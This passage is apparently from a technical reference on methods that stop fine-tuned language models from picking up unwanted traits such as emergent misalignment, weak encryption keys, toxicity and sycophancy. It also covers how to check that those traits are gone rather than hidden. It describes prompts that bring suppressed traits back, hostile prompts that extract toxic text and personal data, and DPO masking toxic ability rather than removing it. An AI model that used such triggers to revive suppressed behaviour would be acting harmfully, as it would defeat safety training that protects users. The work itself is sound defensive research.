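| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

General misalignment fell by more than 90% on every dataset, though each figure comes from a single run. The first row is the most relevant to weak encryption keys. Steering toward evil stopped the insecure code from making the model broadly misaligned, but the model still gave as many bad answers to coding questions. Tan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they inoculated a model with a prompt about malice. To stop a model from writing weak keys, a developer would probably need a direction for writing insecure code.

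### Why adding a trait can reduce it

Suppose that a model's activation along the evil direction starts at 0, and that the training data fit best when it is 3. Let the loss be half the squared distance from 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the weights only need to supply the remaining 1. The table gives the activation that remains after training, once the developer stops intervening. (The numbers are invented.)

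| During training, the developer | Activation left afterwards |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3 |
| Adds 2 | 1 |
| Adds 5 | −2 |
| Subtracts 2 | 5 |

Adding 5 overshoots, so training shifts the weights in the opposite direction and the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with. Similarly, Grant and colleagues found that ordinary training on malicious answers moved the model's activations 5.7 units toward evil, whereas training with the vector moved them 7.0 units away from it.

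The last row shows that changing activations can have a different effect during training than at inference. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona direction while training models on bad medical advice. General misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.2% to 28.4% in Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over three runs each. Random vectors of the same size did not raise it. Their explanation is that the optimiser compensates for the subtraction by moving the weights further toward the persona.

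Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt similarly leaves less for the weights to learn. However, a vector can overshoot, which the prompts did not do. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, prompts that asked for evil lowered the loss on the malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36. The vector lowered the loss only at low strengths. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75 and rose to 3.97 at a strength of 2. Above 0.75, training pushes the weights away from evil, and the protection kept improving as the loss rose.

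A vector may also work when a prompt can't bring out the behaviour. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three such cases in *Inoculation Adapters*. Preventative steering worked well for two, a new cipher and hate speech that the model refused to write, but not for sycophancy in a model without instruction training.

The toy example explains only part of this. Grant and colleagues altered the gradient directly, with no vector in place. When they forced its component along the evil direction to point away from evil, the model scored 0.5 for evil after one pass over the malicious data, instead of 90.0. When they forced it to point toward evil, even harmless data made the model evil. But when they deleted that component, the model still scored 89.6, so it could evidently learn the trait through other directions. Deleting the component during preventative steering weakened the protection but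 did not eliminate it.

### What else preventative steering changes

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering in a 2025 follow-up because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Later work supports this. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they changed the steering strength. Kaczér and colleagues found that steered models learned redefined arithmetic operators about as well as other models, and answered questions in Faroese slightly better.

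These tests can miss how steering affects what else the model learns from the data. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that an ideal method would let the model learn. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the output was in capitals, but steering at a strength of 2 cut this to 50.8%. Strengths of 3 or more blocked both the capitals and the evil behavior. If a developer fine-tunes a model on flawed code to teach it a house style, steering could similarly prevent it from learning much of that style.

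Steering can also affect refusals. Tang and colleagues trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination, while adding a hallucination vector. At the highest strength, the models still scored 70% or more for hallucination, but became far more likely to refuse harmful requests. On one benchmark, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. Much of this change may have only repaired earlier damage, because training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals. With a sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and varied by benchmark. On another test, Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. These results all come from single runs, but they suggest that a developer should test refusals as well as knowledge.

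The clearest failure so far came in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. When they added an evil vector during training, accuracy stayed at 66.0% with a strength of 1 and fell to 38.3% with a strength of 5. In reinforcement learning, the vector changes the answers the model tries as well as how it learns from them, which may explain why the results differed from SFT. An inoculation prompt caused no such loss, so not every method that encourages the trait during training has this problem.

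### Deleting the direction during training

CAFT takes the opposite approach. If u is a direction of length 1, the developer replaces h with h − (h · u)u, which leaves no activation along u. This happens in every forward pass during training, and the gradient's component along u is also removed. In the toy example, the activation stays at 0 whatever the weights are, so the loss can fall only if the model fits the data in another way.

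Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, using directions from sparse autoencoders or from principal component analysis, which finds the main axes along which activations vary. They deleted the directions during training but not during testing. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

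Nadaf got stronger results with the same kind of operation. After Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was trained on bad advice, 27.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Deleting a persona subspace (a set of several directions) throughout training reduced this to zero, whereas deleting a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But deleting the persona subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000.

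A developer who regards the bad advice as the problem would welcome this result. If the data also contain something worth learning, the result is less encouraging, because the experiment doesn't show whether the model lost only the bad character or also part of the skill. Riché and colleagues tested this more directly, using nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits. On average, CAFT gave a worse balance between the two than preventative steering.

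Deleting the direction from the activations has more effect than deleting it from the updates. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace only from the weight gradient, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the change. This version trained fewer of the weights, so it isn't exactly comparable with the one that changed the activations. Removing the subspace from a finished model also had much less effect than removing it during training. Enkhbayar's small experiment on vulnerable code likewise found that holding features at zero had less effect after training than during it.

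### Putting the target in the loss

A developer can penalise changes to the activations instead of overriding them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran the model in training alongside a frozen copy of the original. Whenever one of their 20 features moved further in the misaligned direction than in the frozen copy, they added the squared difference, multiplied by a setting λ, to the loss. They did not penalise movement in the other direction.

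With no penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40% of general answers misaligned. A λ of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a λ of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one avoided most of the incoherence. The same 20 features also worked for bad advice in other domains and for insecure code. Across six domains, a λ of 13,000 cut misalignment by an average of 93%, but the models still gave the bad advice they were trained on almost as often as without the penalty.

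When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass over the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. They then repeated their search for features on the model that had become misaligned again, and found new ones at the same layer that could control the behaviour. Penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. The model had apparently learned to produce the behaviour through features that the penalty did not cover, which is a risk for any method that targets a fixed set of directions.

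A penalty on all changes to activations doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. Kaczér and colleagues penalised the distance between the old and new activations at every fifth layer, and this had almost no effect on misalignment.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) has a different aim, which is to remove knowledge. It uses one set of texts to forget and another to retain. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives its loss as

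‖h_forget − cu‖² + α‖h_retain − h_original‖²,

where u is a fixed random vector and c and α are settings. The first term replaces the model's representation of the forbidden text with noise, and the second keeps its representation of other text close to the original. *Beyond Forgetting* also reports that this kind of training brings out side behaviours.

RMU dates from 2024 and remains a standard point of comparison. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU can lower scores on a test of hazardous biology knowledge without greatly lowering MMLU, but that it is resource-intensive and hard to interpret. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that it disturbs activations without regard to which features they contain. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes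 a variant that scales the random target to the size of the original activations, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still builds on both versions. RMU is not a good choice for weak encryption keys, because the model still has to recognise them in a code review.

### Choosing a direction and a strength

A direction found for one trait sometimes works for another. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, an evil vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but even a strong sycophancy vector reduced evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. Findings also differ on how much emergent misalignment has in common across datasets. Drake and Eberstadt found that persona directions from four kinds of bad data overlapped only slightly, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu's features from financial advice worked in every domain they tried. This may be because a set of 20 features covers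 more than a single direction.

Before training, a developer can compute the gradient on the planned data and check its component along the chosen direction. Preventative steering is more likely to work if the gradient points toward the trait and reverses when the vector is added. For pirate speech in Qwen3-4B, the gradient reversed and steering cut the trait score from 95.2 to 2.5. For hallucination in the same model, the gradient already pointed away from the trait, and steering did almost nothing. The check takes little compute but is unreliable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination gradient reversed strongly, but steering only lowered the score from 99.3 to 86.0. Steering reduced sycophancy in that model even though the gradient had pointed slightly away from the trait before the vector was added.

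The developer has to set the strength through trial runs. Grant and colleagues' work with capital letters suggests including a harmless habit in the training data and finding the highest strength at which the model still learns it. For the key-length problem, the developer could use the house style as the harmless habit, and measure weak keys, general misalignment and refusals at each strength.

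## Comparisons on the same data

Most studies so far compare one method with ordinary training, on data chosen to suit that method. Only a few compare text-based and gradient-based methods directly. In these comparisons, labels on every sentence suppressed toxic text with smaller drawbacks than a penalty did. A ban in the prompt had no effect on one family of models until they were trained with DPO to obey it. Inoculation prompts worked less well on average than adapters, which are removable sets of weights that supply the unwanted trait during training.

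### Labelling every sentence

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) pretrained models from scratch on text that automatic scorers had rated. Each model had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information such as phone numbers, and to follow the official style guide for Python code.

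They compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives. Conditional training puts a tag before each sentence or line of code, marking it as good if its score passes a threshold and bad otherwise. The model then trains on the tags and the text with the ordinary loss. Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the others to keep the number of tokens the same. Unlikelihood trains normally on good sentences and penalises every token of the bad ones. The other two methods, both forms of reward weighting, multiply the ordinary loss by a factor that is smaller for worse text.

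Korbak and colleagues prompted the tagged model with the good tag to generate text. Its samples averaged 0.0011 on the toxicity classifier, 92% lower than the 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. On the other two tasks, tagging also had one of the best trade-offs between suppressing unwanted text and preserving general ability. Only filtering produced fewer style violations.

This is surprising at first, because the tagged model trained on all the toxic text with the full loss. A bad tag is a one-token warning, and Enkhbayar's warnings around vulnerable code had almost no effect. The toy example from the start of this reference may partly explain the result. Ten steps of training on the bad output after a warning raise its probability after a plain request from 0.119 to 0.611. If each step also trains on the good output after a plain request, the probability ends at 0.093. The good text cancels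 most of the spillover through the shared weight, and the model learns to distinguish the two contexts.

Enkhbayar's training sets also contained clean code, so clean text can't be the whole explanation. Enkhbayar's model probably triggered its own bad code by writing the warning first. Korbak and colleagues prevented their model from doing this by setting the probability of the bad tag to zero during generation. A developer who copies their method should do the same, but anyone who can insert the bad tag can still trigger the bad behaviour.

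### What the other methods cost

Unlikelihood greatly reduced toxicity but had only a slight effect on personal information and code style. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts meant to provoke bad outputs, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. The most effective prompt they list for each model led to an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for the tagged model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model. On personal information, however, the unlikelihood model was the least resistant to such prompts.

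One possible reason is that toxic writing reuses a fairly small set of words, so the penalty repeatedly applies to the same tokens. A particular phone number is one of millions and already very unlikely, so the unlikelihood penalty has little effect on it. For code style, the weight chosen for the penalty was 0.01 instead of 1, so a small effect there isn't surprising.

To measure any loss of ability, Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table gives the average scores. A model with random initial weights and no pretraining scored 53.4.

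| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tags | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward weighting, by score | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Reward weighting, by score relative to the model's estimate | 66.0 | 72.7 |

Unlikelihood training worked on toxicity but lowered performance by 3.3 points. It barely worked on personal information, though it did not lower performance there. The toxicity model was also very bad at predicting the last word of a passage. Some of this damage may come from the settings. The penalty applied to sentences with a toxicity probability above about 0.08%, which probably included many harmless ones. It also applied to every word in those sentences, whereas SafeCoder masks the code that the good and bad versions share. A more selective penalty might have done less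 damage.

Filtering was the best or second-best at suppression on every task. But on personal information and code style, it moved the model's predictions furthest from those of GPT-3, which Korbak and colleagues used as a rough measure of lost ability. The measure favours models trained the same way as GPT-3, and it isn't entirely consistent with the code results. With 100 attempts per programming problem, filtering was the only method to match ordinary pretraining, and unlikelihood solved the fewest.

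Reward weighting hardly reduced the bad text. For toxicity, the score-based version multiplies the loss by e raised to the power of the score, which runs from −1 for certainly toxic text to 0 for harmless text. Even the most toxic sentence therefore kept 37% of its normal weight, so the model still learned to write it, only more slowly. The low GLUE scores may instead be due to fewer training updates. Both of these toxicity models trained in batches of 1,024, compared with 64 for the others, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of tokens. Both versions scored much better when trained on personal information, where they used batches of 64.

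Korbak and colleagues also tried ordinary pretraining for the first half or the first 90% of the tokens, followed by each of the five methods. This never did better than using tags from the start. On personal information, the model trained with tags throughout leaked 0.0013 details per character, compared with 0.0018 for the best method applied to the second half. Hostile prompts took ten rounds to extract as much from the model trained with tags throughout as they extracted in one round from a model trained with tags only later.

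### Tags in later models

*Safety Pretraining* measured how often harmful requests succeeded after its finished 1.7-billion-parameter models were trained further on harmless maths problems. The rate was 38.8% with ordinary pretraining and 20.0% with rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons. Adding warning tags and a search that avoids them reduced it to 8.4%. The tags and the search were added together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

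*A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) adds a tag only during fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than adding it during pretraining. When *Safety Pretraining* added its own tag to an ordinarily pretrained model during instruction tuning, harmful requests succeeded about 30% of the time. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that late tags work less well. But the model also hadn't been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, which had nearly halved the rate without any tags, so late tagging accounts for only part of the gap between 30% and 8.4%.

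Sam and colleagues found that starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best with the tag-aware search, but with ordinary sampling, the safest base models trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of their pretraining tokens. Models that started earlier also saw more treated text in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, although safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of treated text.

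A tag can work because of the text it accompanied in training, even if it doesn't express a judgement. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with each document's web address placed before the text. Starting a generation with Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic on a test borrowed from Korbak and colleagues. The address also reduced toxicity in an ordinary model, but by less. A developer who already knows which repositories contain code written with care for security could therefore use their names as tags.

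Filtering looks worse in this later work. In *Safety Pretraining*, models that saw only the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests after the maths training, more than models that saw everything. This may conflict with Korbak and colleagues' results because the tests differ, since a model that rarely writes toxic text unprompted can still comply with a toxic request. Rathi and Radford found that removing whole documents about medicine made it harder to train a model to refuse medical questions later, whereas removing only the medical tokens made it easier. They suggest that after token filtering, the model can refuse by recognising tokens it never trained on. That shortcut wouldn't let a developer train the model to refuse questions about one filtered subject but answer questions about another.

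### A ban in the prompt, before and after DPO

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, studied a prohibition in the system prompt rather than in the training text. It tells a chatbot to avoid one topic and talk about a related one instead. In their example, a chatbot that advises on British universities must not bring up American ones.

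They tested conversations that tend to lead to the forbidden topic, and GPT-4 judged whether the next reply mentioned it.

| Model | Mentions without the ban | Mentions with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after DPO | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after DPO | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

It is safer to conclude that the ban failed than that it did harm. OpenHermes-7B, an open chat model from 2023, got worse by three points, but that is only a little over twice the reported uncertainty, and the larger version didn't change at all. When users asked directly about the forbidden topic, the models often answered and then apologised.

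For the DPO data, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote conversations in which the chatbot eventually mentions the forbidden topic, then criticised the last reply and rewrote it without the mention. The rewritten reply became the preferred response and the original the rejected one. The dataset had 162,000 conversations, and none of the topic pairs in the test appeared in training. After one pass through the data, the ban halved the mentions in OpenHermes-7B and brought the larger model close to GPT-4. General ability hardly changed, with the smaller model going from 5.19 to 5.28 on a ten-point test of conversation quality and the larger from 6.28 to 6.09.

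Without the ban in the prompt, both models mentioned the topics exactly as often as the larger one had before. DPO therefore taught the models to follow a written ban rather than to avoid the topics altogether. This is useful when different customers need different bans. A developer could forbid 1024-bit keys in most products and omit the ban for a team that tests legacy systems. But a developer who wants no weak keys anywhere would have to put the ban in every prompt, and would lose the protection whenever someone removed the ban.

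Castricato and colleagues did not train a model on the rewritten replies alone, and those replies might have produced much of the improvement by themselves, as the secure examples did for StarCoder-1B in the SafeCoder experiments. The test may also understate compliance, because the judge counted any direct or indirect mention as a failure, even in a reply such as "I can't discuss American universities". These rates come from 2023 models, and GPT-4 already followed the ban much better than OpenHermes did, so they are weak evidence of how a model released in 2026 would respond to "never use 1024-bit keys".

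### Supplying the bad trait with removable weights

In June 2026, Riché and colleagues compared several methods for teaching a model one thing from flawed data without teaching it another, including their own, the inoculation adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. The common type, LoRA, multiplies a layer's input x by two thin matrices, A and then B, and adds the result BAx to the layer's output. Because training changes only A and B, a developer can detach the adapter afterwards to recover the original model.

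Suppose again that a dataset teaches a good house style but also weak keys. The developer first trains an adapter on other examples with weak keys but without the house style. The developer then attaches this adapter, freezes it, and trains a second adapter on the flawed dataset. The combined model already writes weak keys, so training puts little pressure on the second adapter to learn them. The developer then throws away the first adapter and keeps the second.

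An inoculation adapter works on the same principle as an inoculation prompt or preventative steering. In most experiments, the training loss started lower with the adapter attached than without it, which supports this. Unlike a prompt, an adapter can be used even when no instruction brings out the trait, as long as the developer can train the trait into it.

Two variants are meant to keep more of the useful learning. For each token, the gated version computes a number between 0 and 1 for each of the adapter's 32 internal components and scales the component by it. Training also adjusts these gates, at 30 times the second adapter's learning rate, so that the model can turn down the bad trait where it doesn't help predict the text. The complementary version also scales the second adapter by one minus the same kind of gate, so the second adapter contributes less and learns less where the bad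 trait helps predict a token.

### Nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits

Riché and colleagues ran nine setups on models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one, the model was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. Other wanted traits included citing academic sources and stating levels of confidence, and other unwanted ones included hate speech, sycophancy and poetic prose. Both traits in a pair tend to spread to new prompts, so a method that simply blocks learning does not count as a success.

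The scores were put on a common scale before being averaged. For the unwanted trait, 0 is the level before training and 1 is the level after ordinary training on the flawed data. If ordinary training raised a trait from 5% to 45% and a method left it at 15%, that method would score 0.25. For the wanted trait, 1 is the level after training on clean data. The averages appear only in plots, so the comparison is best read as a ranking.

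The plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most, but it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more. The complementary version kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training, with suppression similar to steering. CAFT balanced suppression and retention worse than any of these, and a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on unrelated text, did worst.

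The confidence intervals on these averages are wide, and the ranking changed a good deal from one setup to another. Some choices favoured the older methods. In the four emergent misalignment setups, the researchers took the best result from three candidate prompts for both prompting and steering, but used the first adapter they trained. However, they changed CAFT to take its directions from the inoculation adapter's effect on the activations, so the original procedure might have done better or worse.

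The differences were clearest for traits that prompts can't bring out. In one of these setups, Llama-3.1-70B trained on French text in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its place in the word. The model never saw a readable French word. With any of the three adapter methods, it still learned to answer in French but didn't reliably learn the cipher. An inoculation prompt explaining the cipher didn't prevent the model from learning it, because the original model couldn't write in the cipher on request.

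Riché and colleagues also tested whether the adapter's content mattered. A frozen adapter with random weights had no effect. One trained on an irrelevant trait reduced both traits in several setups, though it suppressed the unwanted one much less than the right adapter did. Irrelevant inoculation prompts have a similar effect. Training the adapter on examples from an unrelated source worked about as well as training it on rewritten conversations from the flawed dataset, so one adapter for weak keys could serve several projects.

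### Which triggers remain

In three of the setups, Riché and colleagues looked for prompts that bring back the unwanted trait without asking for it. They tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four kinds revived the trait after inoculation prompting. The researchers found no such triggers for the plain adapter. The gated adapter left some weak triggers in one setup, and the complementary adapter left visible triggers in two, though these were much weaker than the ones left by inoculation prompting.

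The plain adapter has an advantage here because the model may have tied the trait to the adapter, which the developer then removes. A user can't reattach it, but can type something close to an inoculation prompt. An automated auditor searched for harmful behaviour in two setups, and its worst prompts did not make models trained with plain or gated adapters significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence because each audit had only 20 conversations. Models still showed the bad trait when asked for it outright after every kind of training tested, though less so after training on clean data.

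The table combines results from the three studies. The tag, filtering, unlikelihood and reward-weighting rows come from Korbak and colleagues' toxicity task. The two rows on bans give Castricato and colleagues' results for OpenHermes-7B, and the other rows give Riché and colleagues' averages over nine setups.

| Method | What the model sees of the bad behaviour | Suppression | Cost | Leftover cues |
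|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad tags | All of it, after a bad tag | Toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011 | 0.7 points on GLUE | The bad tag, by design |
| Filtering | Only what the filter misses | Close to tags | 1.1 points on GLUE | Hostile prompts still work to some extent |
| Unlikelihood | All of it, with a penalty | Large, and best against hostile prompts | 3.3 points on GLUE | Very few found for toxicity |
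| Reward weighting | All of it, with less weight | Slight | 6 to 14 points on GLUE, perhaps from larger batches | Hostile prompts still work |
| Ban in the prompt | The name of the topic | None (33% to 36%) | None | Not applicable |
| The same ban after DPO | A rejected reply in every pair | 34% to 17% | Almost none | Full rate returns without the ban |
| Inoculation prompt | All of it, after a request for it | Weaker than steering; poor if the prompt can't bring out the trait | Keeps most of the wanted trait | Many, some strong |
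| Preventative steering | All of it, with a vector added | Similar to the complementary adapter | Keeps less of the wanted trait than a prompt | Tested, but not ranked |
| CAFT | All of it, with directions removed | Worse balance than prompting or steering | Included in that balance | Tested, but not ranked |
| Plain inoculation adapter | All of it, plus separate examples for the adapter | Strongest | Keeps less of the wanted trait than prompting or steering | None found |
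| Gated adapter | The same | Stronger than steering | Similar to steering | A few weak ones |
| Complementary adapter | The same | Similar to steering | Keeps about as much as ordinary training | Some, weaker than with a prompt |

Rows from different studies can't be ranked together because toxicity scores, mention rates and normalised trait scores measure different things, and the models range from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. None of the three studies compares warning text, unlikelihood, DPO and steering on the same dataset. Korbak and colleagues come closest to comparing a label with a penalty, but they worked on pretraining, which few developers can afford to repeat.

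A developer could run the missing comparison on a small scale for weak keys, using one set of coding requests, each with a secure and an insecure answer in the same style. Every version of the model would train on the secure answers for the same number of updates, and only the treatment of the insecure answers would vary. The developer could put them after a masked warning, penalise them, use them as rejected responses, or train on them with a steering vector added. One further version should leave them out. If none of the other versions performs better than that one, the insecure answers aren't worth including.

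## Checking that the behaviour is gone and not hidden

The comparison would show the developer how often each version of the model writes weak keys, but a low rate has several possible explanations. The model may write weak keys only when a prompt resembles its training data. Ordinary training on good code might have lowered the rate just as far, or the result may depend on the random seed. The developer can test each explanation, starting by choosing which models to train.

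### Models to compare

| Version | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | Gives the starting rate |
| Direct | Secure and insecure answers, ordinary loss | Confirms that the data teach the habit and that the test detects it |
| Chosen method | The same answers, with the warning, penalty or other treatment | Gives the result of interest |
| Clean | Secure answers only | Shows whether the insecure answers were worth including |
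| Irrelevant | The same answers, with an unrelated prompt or penalty | Shows whether the treatment's content matters |

The four trained versions should differ only in how they treat the insecure answers. For a method that uses a prompt, the irrelevant version needs a prompt of similar length and wording. For a penalty, the irrelevant version could penalise a harmless number that appears about as often as "1024". For steering, it could use a random vector.

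It may be hard to improve on training with text that simply leaves the behaviour out. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small models on text from an artificial grammar, then continued training on text that used only half of the grammar's rules. The models soon almost stopped using the other half, though no term in the loss targeted those rules.

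Fine-tuning on clean data can also make a model less safe, and a developer might blame the method for this. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that two small models fulfilled many more unsafe requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers. The increase was much smaller when they trained a model on its own answers.

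### Prompts with and without cues

The developer then gives every version of the model the same coding requests in three forms. The first mentions neither security nor key length. The second adds cues from the training data, such as the system prompt, the answer format or some old code with a 1024-bit key. The third adds an instruction never to use 1024-bit keys, which should make the model use them less often but can have the opposite effect if the model has conditional misalignment.

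The useful comparison is whether a cue raises the rate more in the treated model than in the untouched and clean ones. A higher rate in the treated model alone is weak evidence, because old code with short keys might lead even the untouched model to write more of them. Looking at each prompt separately also helps. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations, the misalignment that remained under a coding prompt was concentrated in two of the eight test questions.

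Changing the system prompt between training and testing can weaken a behaviour by itself, so every version should face a similar change to keep the comparison fair. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* suggests three independent system prompts, one for training the baseline, one for training with the method and one for testing both. Leaving out the system prompt at test time doesn't solve the problem, since a model can tie a behaviour to the markers that surround it.

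The scoring should distinguish secure keys, insecure keys and answers with no key. Otherwise a model that avoids the question looks as good as one that answers it well, as in the earlier sycophancy tests.

### How many answers to collect

To get a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points on the difference between Enkhbayar's rates of 76.7% and 83.3%, each version needs

n = (1.96/0.10)² × (0.767 × 0.233 + 0.833 × 0.167) ≈ 123 answers.

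The second brackets contain the sum of the two variances, each a rate times one minus that rate. Even 123 answers would not be enough to tell whether the warnings helped a little, because an observed gap of 6.7 points would have an interval from about −3 to +17 points. The developer needs about 560 answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference in scores on each prompt, which removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others. If the two versions' scores had a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, 62 prompts would give the same interval of plus or minus 10 points.

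Rare behaviours need a different calculation, because the formula gives an interval of zero width when the count is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no weak keys in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. With no weak keys in 800 answers, the true rate could still be about 0.4%, or 4,000 weak keys in a million requests. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a weak key.

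These answers also have to come from enough different prompts. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 800 answers, 100 to each of eight questions, but finding no instances of the behaviour would bound its rate only for those eight questions. In an example from Miller, where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score. Sampling even more answers per question can remove at most two thirds of the original variance, while using four times as many questions would remove three quarters.

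Collecting several answers to each prompt is more useful for identifying which prompts produce the unwanted behaviour. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) took 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and treated the majority result as the correct verdict on whether the model refused. A single answer gave the wrong verdict for about 7.5% of prompts, and three answers for about 5%. A developer might therefore run many prompts once, then repeat some of them, including some that looked safe.

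Before trusting these figures, the developer can run a null test by scoring two fresh samples from the same model. There is no true effect in this case, so the analysis should rarely report one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such a test with conditions where the effect is known to exist. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

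### Why several training runs matter more

Collecting more answers from one model gives a better estimate for that model, but it doesn't show what the method would do if the developer ran it again with a different seed. The seed changes the order of the data and sometimes the initial values of added weights.

In the case where Fraser and colleagues found the widest spread, five versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the same data with the same settings, fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests. Sampling noise alone would typically spread five such scores over less than five percentage points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a sampling error of plus or minus 3.4 points on a 1,000-question benchmark, and roughly twice as much variation between training runs.

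Suppose that a method leaves a weak-key rate of 80% on average, and that the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The table shows the standard error of the estimated rate. (The inputs are invented, and each answer comes from a different prompt.)

| Training runs | Answers from each model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 5.4 points |
| 1 | 1,230 | 4.2 points |
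| 5 | 25 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 123 | 2.4 points |

About 125 answers spread over five models give a slightly better estimate than 1,230 answers from one model. With five runs of each method and 123 answers from each model, the 95% interval on the difference between two methods would be about ±8 points, after allowing for the small number of runs.

Real variation can be far larger than this, as it was among Dubiński and colleagues' inoculated models. An average can hide such differences, so the developer should report every run and test the exact model users will get.

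### What the model can still do

The next step is to ask openly for the behaviour. The developer can request a 1024-bit key for testing a legacy system, an explanation of why such keys are unsafe, and a review of code that contains one. A coding model should usually manage all three. The developer can then test general coding, refusals and unrelated text to see what else changed.

A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that nothing was lost, particularly in a small test. The developer should decide beforehand how large a drop is acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within that limit. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* used this kind of equivalence test, with a limit of 3 percentage points, to show that inoculation worked about equally well on three base models.

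A model can keep an ability it rarely uses. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

The researchers had already found vectors in the model's weights that made toxic words more likely. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, but made many tiny changes across the layers that shifted the model's activations so that they triggered the vectors less often. When the researchers made a small edit to the weights to reverse this shift, toxicity returned to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. The result concerns one small, old model, but later work on unlearning supports the same conclusion.

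### Brief retraining

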